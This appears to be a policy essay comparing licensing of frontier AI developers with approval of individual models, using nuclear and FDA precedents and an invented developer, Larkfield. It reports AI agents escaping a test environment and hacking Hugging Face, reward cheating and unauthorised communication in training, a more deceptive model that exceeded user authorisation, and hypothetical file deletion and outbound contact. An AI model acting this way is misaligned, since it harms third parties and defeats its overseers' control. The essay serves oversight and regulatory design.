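AI developers have been compared with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. American law therefore regulates banks largely as companies and drugs largely as products. A widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring against new attacks, so its developer is more like a bank than a drug maker.

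They conclude that a law should cover companies that do a lot of frontier research. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a trigger to need revising less often than one based on models, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology.

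Licensing the developer would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. It would report a major decision sooner, whether it called it a release, an update or something else.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several rules that could apply to covered companies. The lightest is disclosure. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option they mention is oversight like that of nuclear plants, with site licences and constant inspection. They endorse none of these in particular and say they may disagree with each other about the details. A reader could agree with them about the trigger and still oppose a licence, because a licence also requires a regulator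 to judge in advance whether a company is competent.

### Critics, small developers and split companies

Two publications from earlier in 2025 take a different view, though neither is a reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts advising the state, says that general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics are undesirable. Its main example is DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that produced a highly influential model. The report adds that a threshold based on company size could cover a large firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

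A trigger based on AI spending largely avoids the second problem because it ignores a company's other business. The report's warning is mostly about conventional measures such as headcount, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears, though DeepSeek is still a good objection.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an earlier version of the report, that the special problems of these models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, who vary considerably. They also partly answer the point about o1 by arguing that, with the same reasoning time, a model with more training computation tends to do better. They would use training computation as a first filter and then test what the models can do.

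A company could spend $200 million on a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon and still fall well below Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold, although they say a frontier system may cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier. A second set of company rules might cover such models if only a few firms made them. If many people had them, strict controls on possession would threaten personal liberty, and governments would need to invest heavily in defences. *California SB 53* (2025) likewise acknowledges that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

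The licensing trigger could instead be performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That would cover a capable small company whatever its budget, but someone has to run the tests, which raises the measurement problems again. Maldonado also prefers a definition based on abilities, which the federal testing centre CAISI would update regularly. A spending trigger is easier to apply and suits the largest companies, but identifying capable companies that spend less requires some test of their models.

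A company might also evade the limit by splitting its research among subsidiaries that each spend just under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. California's SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as part of the developer's own, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

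Splitting is harder to deal with when the firms are independent. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz notes in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that several parties increasingly train a model in stages. Each firm may then spend too little to come under the law, and a rule about affiliates would not help. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers a related trick, in which a developer trains one model across many small computing clusters. His remedies include registering clusters above a certain speed or memory, tracking chips, examining accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. The last two could also expose firms that had divided up a project.

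Recent proposals combine the two kinds of trigger. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover developers that train very large models and also either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would therefore miss the $200 million company, and also a big spender whose models were small but highly capable.

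### What an inspector would look for

To license an AI developer, a regulator would need criteria for judging the company. Seven could come from the tests that nuclear regulators apply to operators, although an AI inspector would need different evidence for most of them.

**Control of safety policy.** Britain's nuclear regulator held back the Sizewell C licence partly because a holding company controlled the applicant's key safety policies. An inspector of AI developers could read a developer's governing documents and its agreements with investors and cloud providers to see who can change the safety framework, order a release or restart a halted training run. Smith begins his case for licensing with OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and five of the six directors lost their seats. An inspector would want to know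 who could have made a binding safety decision that week. A developer would fail this check if an investor or supplier could force a release against the board's judgement.

**Staffing and competence.** The developer could list every post on which safe training and operation depend, such as the people who watch running agents and those who can cut off the agents' access. Qualifications alone are weak evidence of competence in a field this new, so the inspector would interview the people in these posts, show them the log of a past incident and ask what they would have done. A bad sign would be a vital job that only one person can do, or a monitoring team that stays the same size while the number of agents grows tenfold.

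**Security.** Smith suggests requiring secure buildings and hardware, limits on who can access a model, programmes against insider threats, and hardware-based protection for the weights. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) includes measures against model theft among possible duties for frontier developers in Britain. An inspector should also check that the developer protects its algorithmic secrets, for the reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give. The best evidence would come from hiring a team to try to steal a harmless decoy file. A developer that cannot say who has copied its weights, or whose former employees can still log in, should not have a licence.

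**Containment of training and testing.** After the Hugging Face breach, an inspector would have to examine systems that no customer uses. The developer would supply a map of every route from its test environment to the internet and records of each time a model tried to get out. Monitoring should run on separate systems that the model cannot alter. Smith would also require regular evaluations during training, which could show when a model had become too capable for its containment. The clearest failure would be a developer learning from the victim that its model had broken into another company's computers.

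**Internal challenge.** A nuclear licensee has an assurance team that can advise stopping work. Smith notes that several AI companies have said they would not continue with a system if evaluations during training revealed serious problems. An inspector can ask who would give the order to stop, and that person should not be responsible for the release date. The inspector could then request a drill in which the assurance team halts a real but unimportant training run. If managers restart it without answering the team's concerns, the team has no real power to stop work. A team that has never stopped anything is harder to judge, because the company may be careful or the team may be timid.

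Employees who report a developer for breaking the law or its own safety policy also need protection, which a licence condition could provide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that many whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal acts, and that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking the law.

An inspector could compare the developer's internal log of incidents with what it has told the regulator. A log full of near misses that were never reported would be a failure, and an empty log from a company running thousands of agents would be almost as worrying. The California report finds some evidence that people often fail to report incidents, such as bad reactions to vaccines, even where the law requires it. American aviation encourages candour by letting people report confidentially. The definition of an incident also has to be clear. Institute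 for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that legal uncertainty about the scope of the European duty may weaken reporting.

**Understanding of models from elsewhere.** A nuclear licensee must understand a reactor that another company designed. An AI developer may likewise build on other people's models, by fine-tuning published weights or by using a supplier's model to write code and training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a badly behaved model could spread its faults if a company used it to build new models or to monitor the company's security. The inspector would ask for the developer's own tests of each such model. A developer that does not retest a model after the supplier changes it does not control its own product. The inspector would also ask for a plan in case the developer lost the supplier.

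Some of these tests should count more than others. A company that is short of staff can hire more while it works under licence conditions, but it should not start work if somebody outside it controls its safety policy or if nobody inside it can stop a run.

### A developer with no record

A new company has no incident log, released models or halted runs to inspect. Evidence about the company becomes available in stages, in much the same order as evidence about its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a developer can estimate its training computation in advance, but can evaluate a model only after building it and measure the model's effects on society only after deployment.

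| Test | What an inspector can judge before training | What only a trial can show |
|---|---|---|
| Control of safety policy | Ownership, contracts and the board's powers | Whether directors use those powers when a deadline is close |
| Staffing and competence | Posts, experience and interviews | Whether the team copes with real alarms |
| Security | Access controls and the result of a staged theft | Whether staff follow the rules when these slow them down |
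| Containment | The network's layout and tests with harmless software | How staff respond when a real model looks for a way out |
| Internal challenge | The assurance team's formal powers | Whether managers accept a halt that costs them money |
| Incident reporting | Procedures and deadlines | Whether near misses reach the regulator |
| Models from elsewhere | The developer's own tests of them | Whether it tests again after an update |

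Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger includes companies that plan to spend $1 billion in the current year, so it could apply to a well-funded newcomer before it trained anything. The regulator would also need a way to make the newcomer come forward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that access to the latest AI chips could depend on joining the regulatory scheme. This would give the regulator influence over the company before it has a model, because it needs the chips first.

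The trial could work like the nuclear practice of shadow working. The company would train a fairly small model using all the procedures it proposed for a large one, and inspectors would run unannounced drills. If the company did well, it could move to larger runs in stages, with the regulator checking each time that the staff and containment were still adequate for the scale of the work.

A serious weakness of such a trial is that a small model may never attempt the things a large one would, so containment that works in the trial may fail later. A nuclear company in shadow working has no reactor yet either, but its engineers can at least calculate how the reactor will behave. Passing the trial would therefore justify little more than the next step up in size.

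A newcomer that starts from published weights needs different treatment because it may have a powerful model on its first day without doing a large training run. The regulator would learn little from a trial with a small model, so the inspector should watch the company handle the model it intends to use, with tight limits on what that model can access.

If the founders have worked at established developers, a regulator could ask about their conduct there. The answers would be useful evidence about them as individuals, but a researcher who behaved carefully under somebody else's security team may not know how to build such a team. A regulator should be equally cautious about procedures copied from an established developer.

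### Objections to licensing developers

**It would protect the companies that already dominate.** Smith, who favours considering licences, accepts that complex rules could lock in a handful of powerful firms. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars of sales, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for a decision. A shortage of inspectors would have the same effect. The opinion writer amuse raises this concern about the FRONTIER Act in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The bill would make the largest developers hire licensed private assessors. But this duty would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

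The usual reply is to set a high threshold, which does spare start-ups. But it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, so no single threshold can fully answer both this objection and the DeepSeek objection. Arnold and Bernardo suggest lighter duties for smaller firms, and exemptions for models that have caused no trouble after months of use. A short legal deadline for decisions would also help. Licensing would still reduce competition somewhat, and whether it is worth doing anyway depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

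**The industry would capture its regulator.** Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities, so a new agency would have to recruit from the firms it oversees, and its staff might hope to return to them. Developers are also helping to write the rules. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near term, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The disaster would also have to result from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped from its developer. There may be a good reason for each limit, but developers have an interest in making their models hard to stop.

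Smith's remedy is a regulator with its own technical staff and enough computing power to run its own experiments. Publishing the reasons for each licence would let outsiders spot favouritism. Private assessors do not solve the problem, because the company they assess may also be their customer. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), which is sceptical of sweeping AI oversight, also doubts that licensed verifiers would be independent. Capture is a risk of almost any oversight, but it does more harm when the regulator decides who may enter the market.

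**Companies would produce paperwork instead of safety.** This will happen if inspectors mostly read policies. The drills and staged thefts are meant to prevent it, because a company cannot pass them by writing a better document. They cost more than reading policies, and inspectors would have to keep changing them as companies learn what to expect. A regulator with thirty inspectors might still learn more from one surprise drill than from a thousand pages of procedures.

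**There is no agreed standard for a competent AI developer.** Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of operating experience, but Smith describes the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy. A regulator could therefore license an orderly, well-staffed company whose safety methods turn out to be useless.

The reply works for some of the seven tests. A regulator can find out whether a former employee can still download the weights, or who may overrule the safety team, without a theory of machine intelligence. Containment and technical competence have no settled standard, and a licence would give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. The regulator could limit this excess confidence by stating which tests rest on established practice and which on its own judgement, and by revising those based on judgement as it learns from incidents.

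**Disclosure and liability are enough.** Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers are already expected to take reasonable care under American common law. On this view, a company that may have to pay damages has a strong reason to be careful, and it knows its own systems better than any official. Disclosure helps customers, insurers and courts judge the company. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht discusses Ball's separate proposal for a largely private system. Leicht also prefers markets to heavy government intervention, but only while ordinary market incentives govern how companies develop AI.

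Liability works best when victims can trace the harm to a company that is able to pay. A company worth a few billion dollars could not compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic, and a court would act only after the harm was done. Smith says many people want rules that apply earlier because the harm could be so severe. Disclosure can work before harm occurs, but the California report acknowledges that it does not guarantee accountability. The report proposes adding outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which could reveal most of what a licensing inspector would look for.

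If the law required only disclosure, a regulator could learn that a company had no working security and still be unable to stop it from training a model. An emergency power would narrow this gap. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licence would add the power to refuse an unfit company before any danger was imminent. That power is useful only if the regulator can tell which companies are unfit.

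## Choosing who needs which permission, and when

A government that wants to control frontier AI through permissions can choose from four basic regimes: approving only models, licensing only developers, doing both as separate decisions, or granting a named company one combined permission to run a named model. Separate decisions would each have their own evidence, expiry date and grounds for withdrawal.

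The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used three of these. It once issued separate licences for biological medicines and the places that made them, and later merged the two. It has also run a pilot in which it assessed software companies before assessing their products.

### Why the FDA merged its biologics licences

Biologics, such as vaccines, blood products and antibodies, are medicines that come from living sources. A manufacturer used to need a product licence for the medicine and an establishment licence for the facility. The establishment licence was narrower than a nuclear operator licence, because it mainly concerned the premises and the controls on production.

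In May 1996 the FDA stopped requiring a separate establishment application for four categories of product, including monoclonal antibodies for use in the body and short synthetic peptides. Its *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996) explains that better laboratory methods had made it possible to evaluate these products more clearly by testing them in finished form. The FDA kept the separate application for vaccines, partly because healthy people take them, and for blood, because tests on the finished product might miss an infectious contaminant.

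The FDA first proposed to exempt any "well-characterized" biotechnology product. After reading the public comments, it decided it might never define the phrase clearly enough for applicants, so it listed the exempt categories instead. A law that gave easier treatment to "well-understood" AI models would face the same problem.

Congress put a single licence for all biologics into law in 1997, and the FDA changed its regulations two years later. The aim was to reduce paperwork and make the process more like the one for ordinary drugs. The FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999) gives the example of a company that makes four blood products at three sites and wants to change how it irradiates them. The company would have had to file 12 applications under the old system, but only has to file one under the new system.

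Before it grants the single licence, the FDA must still find both that the product is safe, pure and potent and that the facility meets standards designed to keep it so. Inspectors now check on site much of what manufacturers used to send in on paper. If a licence covers several products and locations, as it can for blood, the FDA can leave out a location that fails.

Frontier models resemble blood more than synthetic peptides in that tests of the finished product could miss a fault. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so a regulator would also want to know how the developer trained it. The biologics case supports examining both the product and its maker, but gives little support for making companies file two sets of forms.

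### Why the Pre-Cert pilot ended

In July 2017 the FDA began its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot for software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease. Companies can update their software quickly, and the agency thought a legal framework from 1976 was poorly suited to such products. It planned to assess each company's culture and working methods, shorten the review of that company's products, and monitor how the products performed in use.

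*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) reports that the agency limited the pilot to nine companies because a federal law restricts sending identical requests for information to ten or more companies. Few of their devices were suitable. The agency could not make the companies provide extra information, and it struggled to compare what they volunteered. Every product went through the ordinary review, so the pilot never tested what would happen if the FDA relied on an appraisal of the company to let a product onto the market.

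The agency collected 250 performance measures on topics such as complaints, defects, security and how often a company had to reverse a software release. It learned more from these than from written procedures alone. But it had not set its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

FDA staff also had trouble using somebody else's appraisal. Reviewers could work with a plain statement that the company had passed, or with a full report they could examine in depth, but a summary between the two raised more questions than it answered. A regulator that kept AI licences and model approvals separate would face this problem whenever its licensing inspectors passed their findings to its model reviewers.

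The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 because it could not practically run the programme under existing law. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority. The FDA still thought company appraisals could make product reviews shorter and less frequent if Congress passed a new law.

Even without the legal obstacle, the FDA would have needed to review products. It found that a company appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for new or higher-risk ones. It could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which the appraisal would be enough. This is a serious problem for a regime that licenses AI developers without reviewing their models, because frontier models are new and some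 are very risky.

### The four regimes in five cases

The table applies each regime to five kinds of company, assuming that models need approval at release and developers need a licence before large-scale training.

| Case | Model approval only | Developer licence only | Both, kept separate | One combined permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains and runs its own model | Covers release but misses training | Covers training, but nobody outside checks each model | Covers both, and the regulator judges the company once | Covers both, but each new model reopens the judgement of the company |
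| Others run an open-weight model | One approval serves every operator | Controls the publisher until it publishes | One approval, plus a licence for the publisher | Each operator needs its own review of the same model |
| A cloud host rents out computers | The host checks that the model has approval | The law must say whether hosts need a licence | The host meets security standards under its customer's licence | The customer's permission names the host |
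| A firm substantially modifies a model | The modified model needs approval | Nobody checks the model if the firm is too small to need a licence | The modified model needs approval, and the firm needs a licence only for large-scale training | The regulator reviews the firm and the whole model |
| A newcomer builds on an approved model | Needs nothing more within the approved uses | May need a licence for a modest product | Needs nothing more unless it takes over the safeguards | Cannot use the developer's permission |

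When a developer runs its own model, only one operator uses the model's separate approval. Separating that approval from the operator's licence is still useful because the company changes more slowly than its models. Under a combined permission, the regulator would have to re-examine the board and the security team for each model, or reuse its earlier findings. Reusing them amounts to licensing the company separately. The FDA allowed something similar in 1996, when it let applicants refer to establishment information that it had already approved.

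Separate licensing and approval reviews can duplicate work if both teams ask how the developer runs its evaluations. To avoid this, the licensing team could examine the evaluation staff and their methods, and the approval team could examine the results for the particular model.

Separate permissions also help when a developer fails. If a company lost its licence because its security had failed, another licensed company could take over an approved model that hospitals were using. Under a combined permission, the new company would also have to wait for a new review of the model.

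The case for separate model approval is strongest for open weights. A regulator cannot license everyone who downloads a model, so its most important decision is whether to approve the model before publication. A developer licence is useful until then, because it covers training and the protection of the weights from theft. After publication, the regulator can punish the publisher for breaking a condition, but it cannot recall the copies. It might also license companies that run the model on a very large scale, without examining the model again for each one.

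The FDA's 1996 biologics rule offers a workable model for cloud hosts. Before the rule, each contract facility that did significant manufacturing needed its own licence. The rule let one applicant list all the facilities and take responsibility for meeting the standards, though the contractors still had to follow good manufacturing practice. An AI developer could likewise name its host, and inspectors could visit the data centre under the developer's licence.

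The comparison is weaker when one host serves several frontier developers, because each developer's licence application would lead to another examination of the same building. With a separate security certificate for the host, one examination would be enough. A host that also sells access to a model may control the safeguards and can see some of what users do, so the regulator should treat it as a deployer for that part of its business.

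A firm that modifies a model needs a fresh review of whatever its changes could have affected. If it has trained an approved model further on biological data, for example, the regulator should repeat the tests for biological weapons. A regime that only licensed developers would miss the change if the firm was too small to need a licence. A combined permission would require the regulator to examine the whole firm and the whole model because of one alteration, even though the firm may be unable to explain how somebody else trained the original.

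Newcomers gain the most from separating approval of the model from licensing of the operator. Suppose a start-up sells a legal research tool that sends questions to an approved model, and the developer still runs the model and its safeguards. The start-up has changed neither, so a second safety review would add little. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly excludes firms that build products on frontier systems from those that should have to justify the systems' safety. If the start-up instead downloads the weights and gives the model access to its clients' computers, it controls the safeguards itself, and the regulator has reason to check whether it can manage them.

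### The permission that would have applied to the Hugging Face breach

The July breach of Hugging Face happened before any decision about release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with fewer safeguards than its products have. Agents escaped the isolated test environment, communicated when they were supposed to work alone, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

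A regime that approved models only at release would therefore not have covered the main model involved. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, days after Axios reported that officials had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Approval for customers to use Sol would have assumed certain safeguards were on, but OpenAI's test did not include all of them. The company later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold.

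A separate permission for internal use might not have covered the breach either. If the law defined internal use as employees using a model for their work, a developer could still test a dangerous model without permission. The law would have to cover testing as well, or make testing part of the permission to train.

A developer licence would have been in force throughout. Some of the behaviour appeared during training in May, and an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access late that month. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier activity was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

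OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An inspector could have found the gap in April by asking for a list of activities that nobody monitored, though it is easier to pick the right question in hindsight. OpenAI had tested its containment, and an inspector who did not know about the flaws that the agents later found might have accepted it.

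The model's training contributed too. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) as of security. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A regulator could require developers to stop a run if such behaviour passed an agreed limit, which would have given OpenAI a reason to stop before the July tests.

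Outsiders know less about the early warnings than about the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published an analysis in August, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June, the period that matters most for judging the company. A licensing authority would choose which dates to examine, so it could include those months.

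Documents that developers write to comply with current laws also cover this period only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight.

After the breach, OpenAI imposed its own hold point. For two weeks it paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on the latest models it planned to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until it had more evidence about alignment and safeguards. OpenAI also assessed individual workloads before restarting them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*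 (2026) cites early evidence about the hacking ability of its coming Astra model as a second reason for stricter controls.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

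Model approval fits this case well because the model already existed and OpenAI had test results and a planned release date. A regulator would have decided whether to approve the model before the planned October launch, using OpenAI's results and perhaps its own tests. A developer licence alone would have left the decision with OpenAI, which chose not to release the model.

The episode shows that a developer can stop a release without being legally required to. But another company, or the same one under more commercial pressure, might choose differently. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the company sets a particularly high standard for release to users. A model that fails this standard might meet a lower one for internal use, so a decision not to release a model doesn't settle what employees may do with it.

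Another OpenAI case shows why internal use needs its own decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, improved the monitoring and then restored limited access. A single approval before internal use would probably have relied on the earlier evaluations and missed the same failures. The regulator would do better to allow a small trial first and decide on wider access afterwards.

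In another training incident, on 20 September, a different model got limited access to the internet. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The September alert may not have been in that category, but an inspector would want to know why stopping the run took so long.

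OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after strengthening its defences and testing them with attacks by its own agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. With a training hold point, the regulator could have required independent checks before OpenAI restarted.

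### One developer in a staged regime

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's controls into stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI itself decides whether a model moves on, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. A law could require a regulator's permission at similar points, much as a nuclear licensee needs consent at hold points during construction.

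Suppose Larkfield, an invented company that has sold small models for three years, wants to train its first frontier model. In January it applies for a developer licence. Inspectors examine who controls its safety policy, stage the theft of a decoy file and watch its assurance team halt a small training run. They find that at weekends the team cannot reach anyone with authority to stop a run. Larkfield sets up a duty rota, and the regulator grants the licence in late April. The licence allows the company to prepare a large training run but not to start it.

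To pass the first hold point, Larkfield submits a *safety case* for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* extends the idea to development, which includes training and fine-tuning. The system does not exist yet, so Larkfield has to argue that its training process is safe.

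It bases the case on guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI proposed on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes three parts:

- *Alignment training.* Larkfield checks its training tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating, and penalises attempts to tamper with the test environment. The automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. Larkfield also measures how often the model recognises a test and sets a level at which training must stop.
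- *Containment.* Teams attack the isolated environment, and every service the model can reach, using partly trained versions of frontier models. They carry out a safety analysis before each exercise.
- *Monitoring.* A live system looks for dangerous actions, alerts a person on duty and automatically pauses the affected run. Larkfield stores the records in a form that neither the model nor its staff can alter.

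OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The regulator therefore approves a run of a stated size, with conditions for stopping it, without claiming to have shown that the finished model will be safe. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expected its expanded monitoring system to add about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitored.

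Most of the evidence at this stage concerns Larkfield's tasks, computers and staff, so the regulator lets its licensing inspectors lead the review, with help from a model specialist. Two separate teams doing full reviews would mostly examine the same evidence.

Larkfield starts training in May. In June the monitor detects an attempt by the model to contact an outside server, and the system pauses the run. Larkfield closes the route and explains why its earlier tests missed it. An inspector repeats the attempt, and the regulator allows training to resume after a week. Under a licence without a training hold point, Larkfield might have decided for itself that the repair was good enough.

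When training ends in late July, Larkfield asks permission for its employees to use the model with tools, which increases what the model can reach. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post, explains that employees can give a model more access to the internet, Slack (a workplace messaging service), code repositories and internal systems. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment.

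The regulator tests the model and allows 40 engineers to use it for two weeks. During the trial, the model deletes files that an engineer had asked it only to sort. Larkfield restricts the model's permissions and adds a test for this fault, and the regulator then allows all technical staff to use the model. The regulator does not examine the board or the building again, because the licence already covers them.

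The release review begins during internal use. The regulator runs its published tests, reads the records of the trial and decides which tools and safeguards belong in the approved operating envelope. In mid-September it approves customer access through Larkfield's computers but does not approve publication of the weights. A start-up can then build on the model within the envelope without another approval.

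### Counting the reviews in a year

Suppose Larkfield has a busy first year. It starts a second large run in August and releases the resulting model in December. It also makes six updates to the first model during the autumn. Two are large enough to need re-approval, and Larkfield only has to notify the regulator of the other four.

| Review | Number | Weeks for each | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
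| Developer licence | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Training run | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Restart after an incident | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal use with tools | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Release | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Re-approval of an update | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **39** |

If the training, internal-use and release reviews ran one after another, with Larkfield idle during each, they would delay a model by nine weeks. That is longer than the seven weeks a leading model typically stays ahead. Larkfield can avoid some of the delay by submitting its training case while it prepares the run, and by starting the release review during internal use. If it would have spent two weeks on internal use anyway, the reviews add about four weeks.

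A simpler separate regime, with a licence and approval at release, would need only five reviews in the same year. The five it would leave out cover training, the restart and internal use. Those are the reviews most relevant to OpenAI's incidents in July and September, so a government that removed them to save time would lose much of the protection it wanted.

The next count covers the four basic regimes, without the additional hold points, in two cases. In the first, Larkfield needs four release decisions in a year, for two new models and two major updates. In the second, a developer publishes a model and 30 other companies run it. If a regime requires a company licence, the developer and each of the 30 companies must hold one.

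| Regime | Larkfield's four release decisions | One published model with 30 other operators |
|---|---|---|
| Model approval only | 4 model reviews | 1 model review |
| Developer licence only | 1 company review | 31 company reviews |
| Both, kept separate | 4 model and 1 company | 1 model and 31 company |
| One combined permission | 4 model and 4 company | 31 model and 31 company |

Approving models separately from licensing operators saves three company reviews for Larkfield and 30 model reviews for the published model. The actual saving would be smaller, because a regulator could repeat a recent review more quickly. Most of the remaining work for the published model is licensing its operators. A government could reduce that work by exempting small operators, but the regulator would then have to assume, when approving the model, that some of them will run it badly.

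The ten reviews in Larkfield's staged year would take 195 person-weeks if each needed a team of five. With 44 working weeks in a year, that is the work of between four and five full-time reviewers. For five similar developers, the regulator would need about 22 reviewers, plus computer engineers, test writers and staff for surprise inspections.
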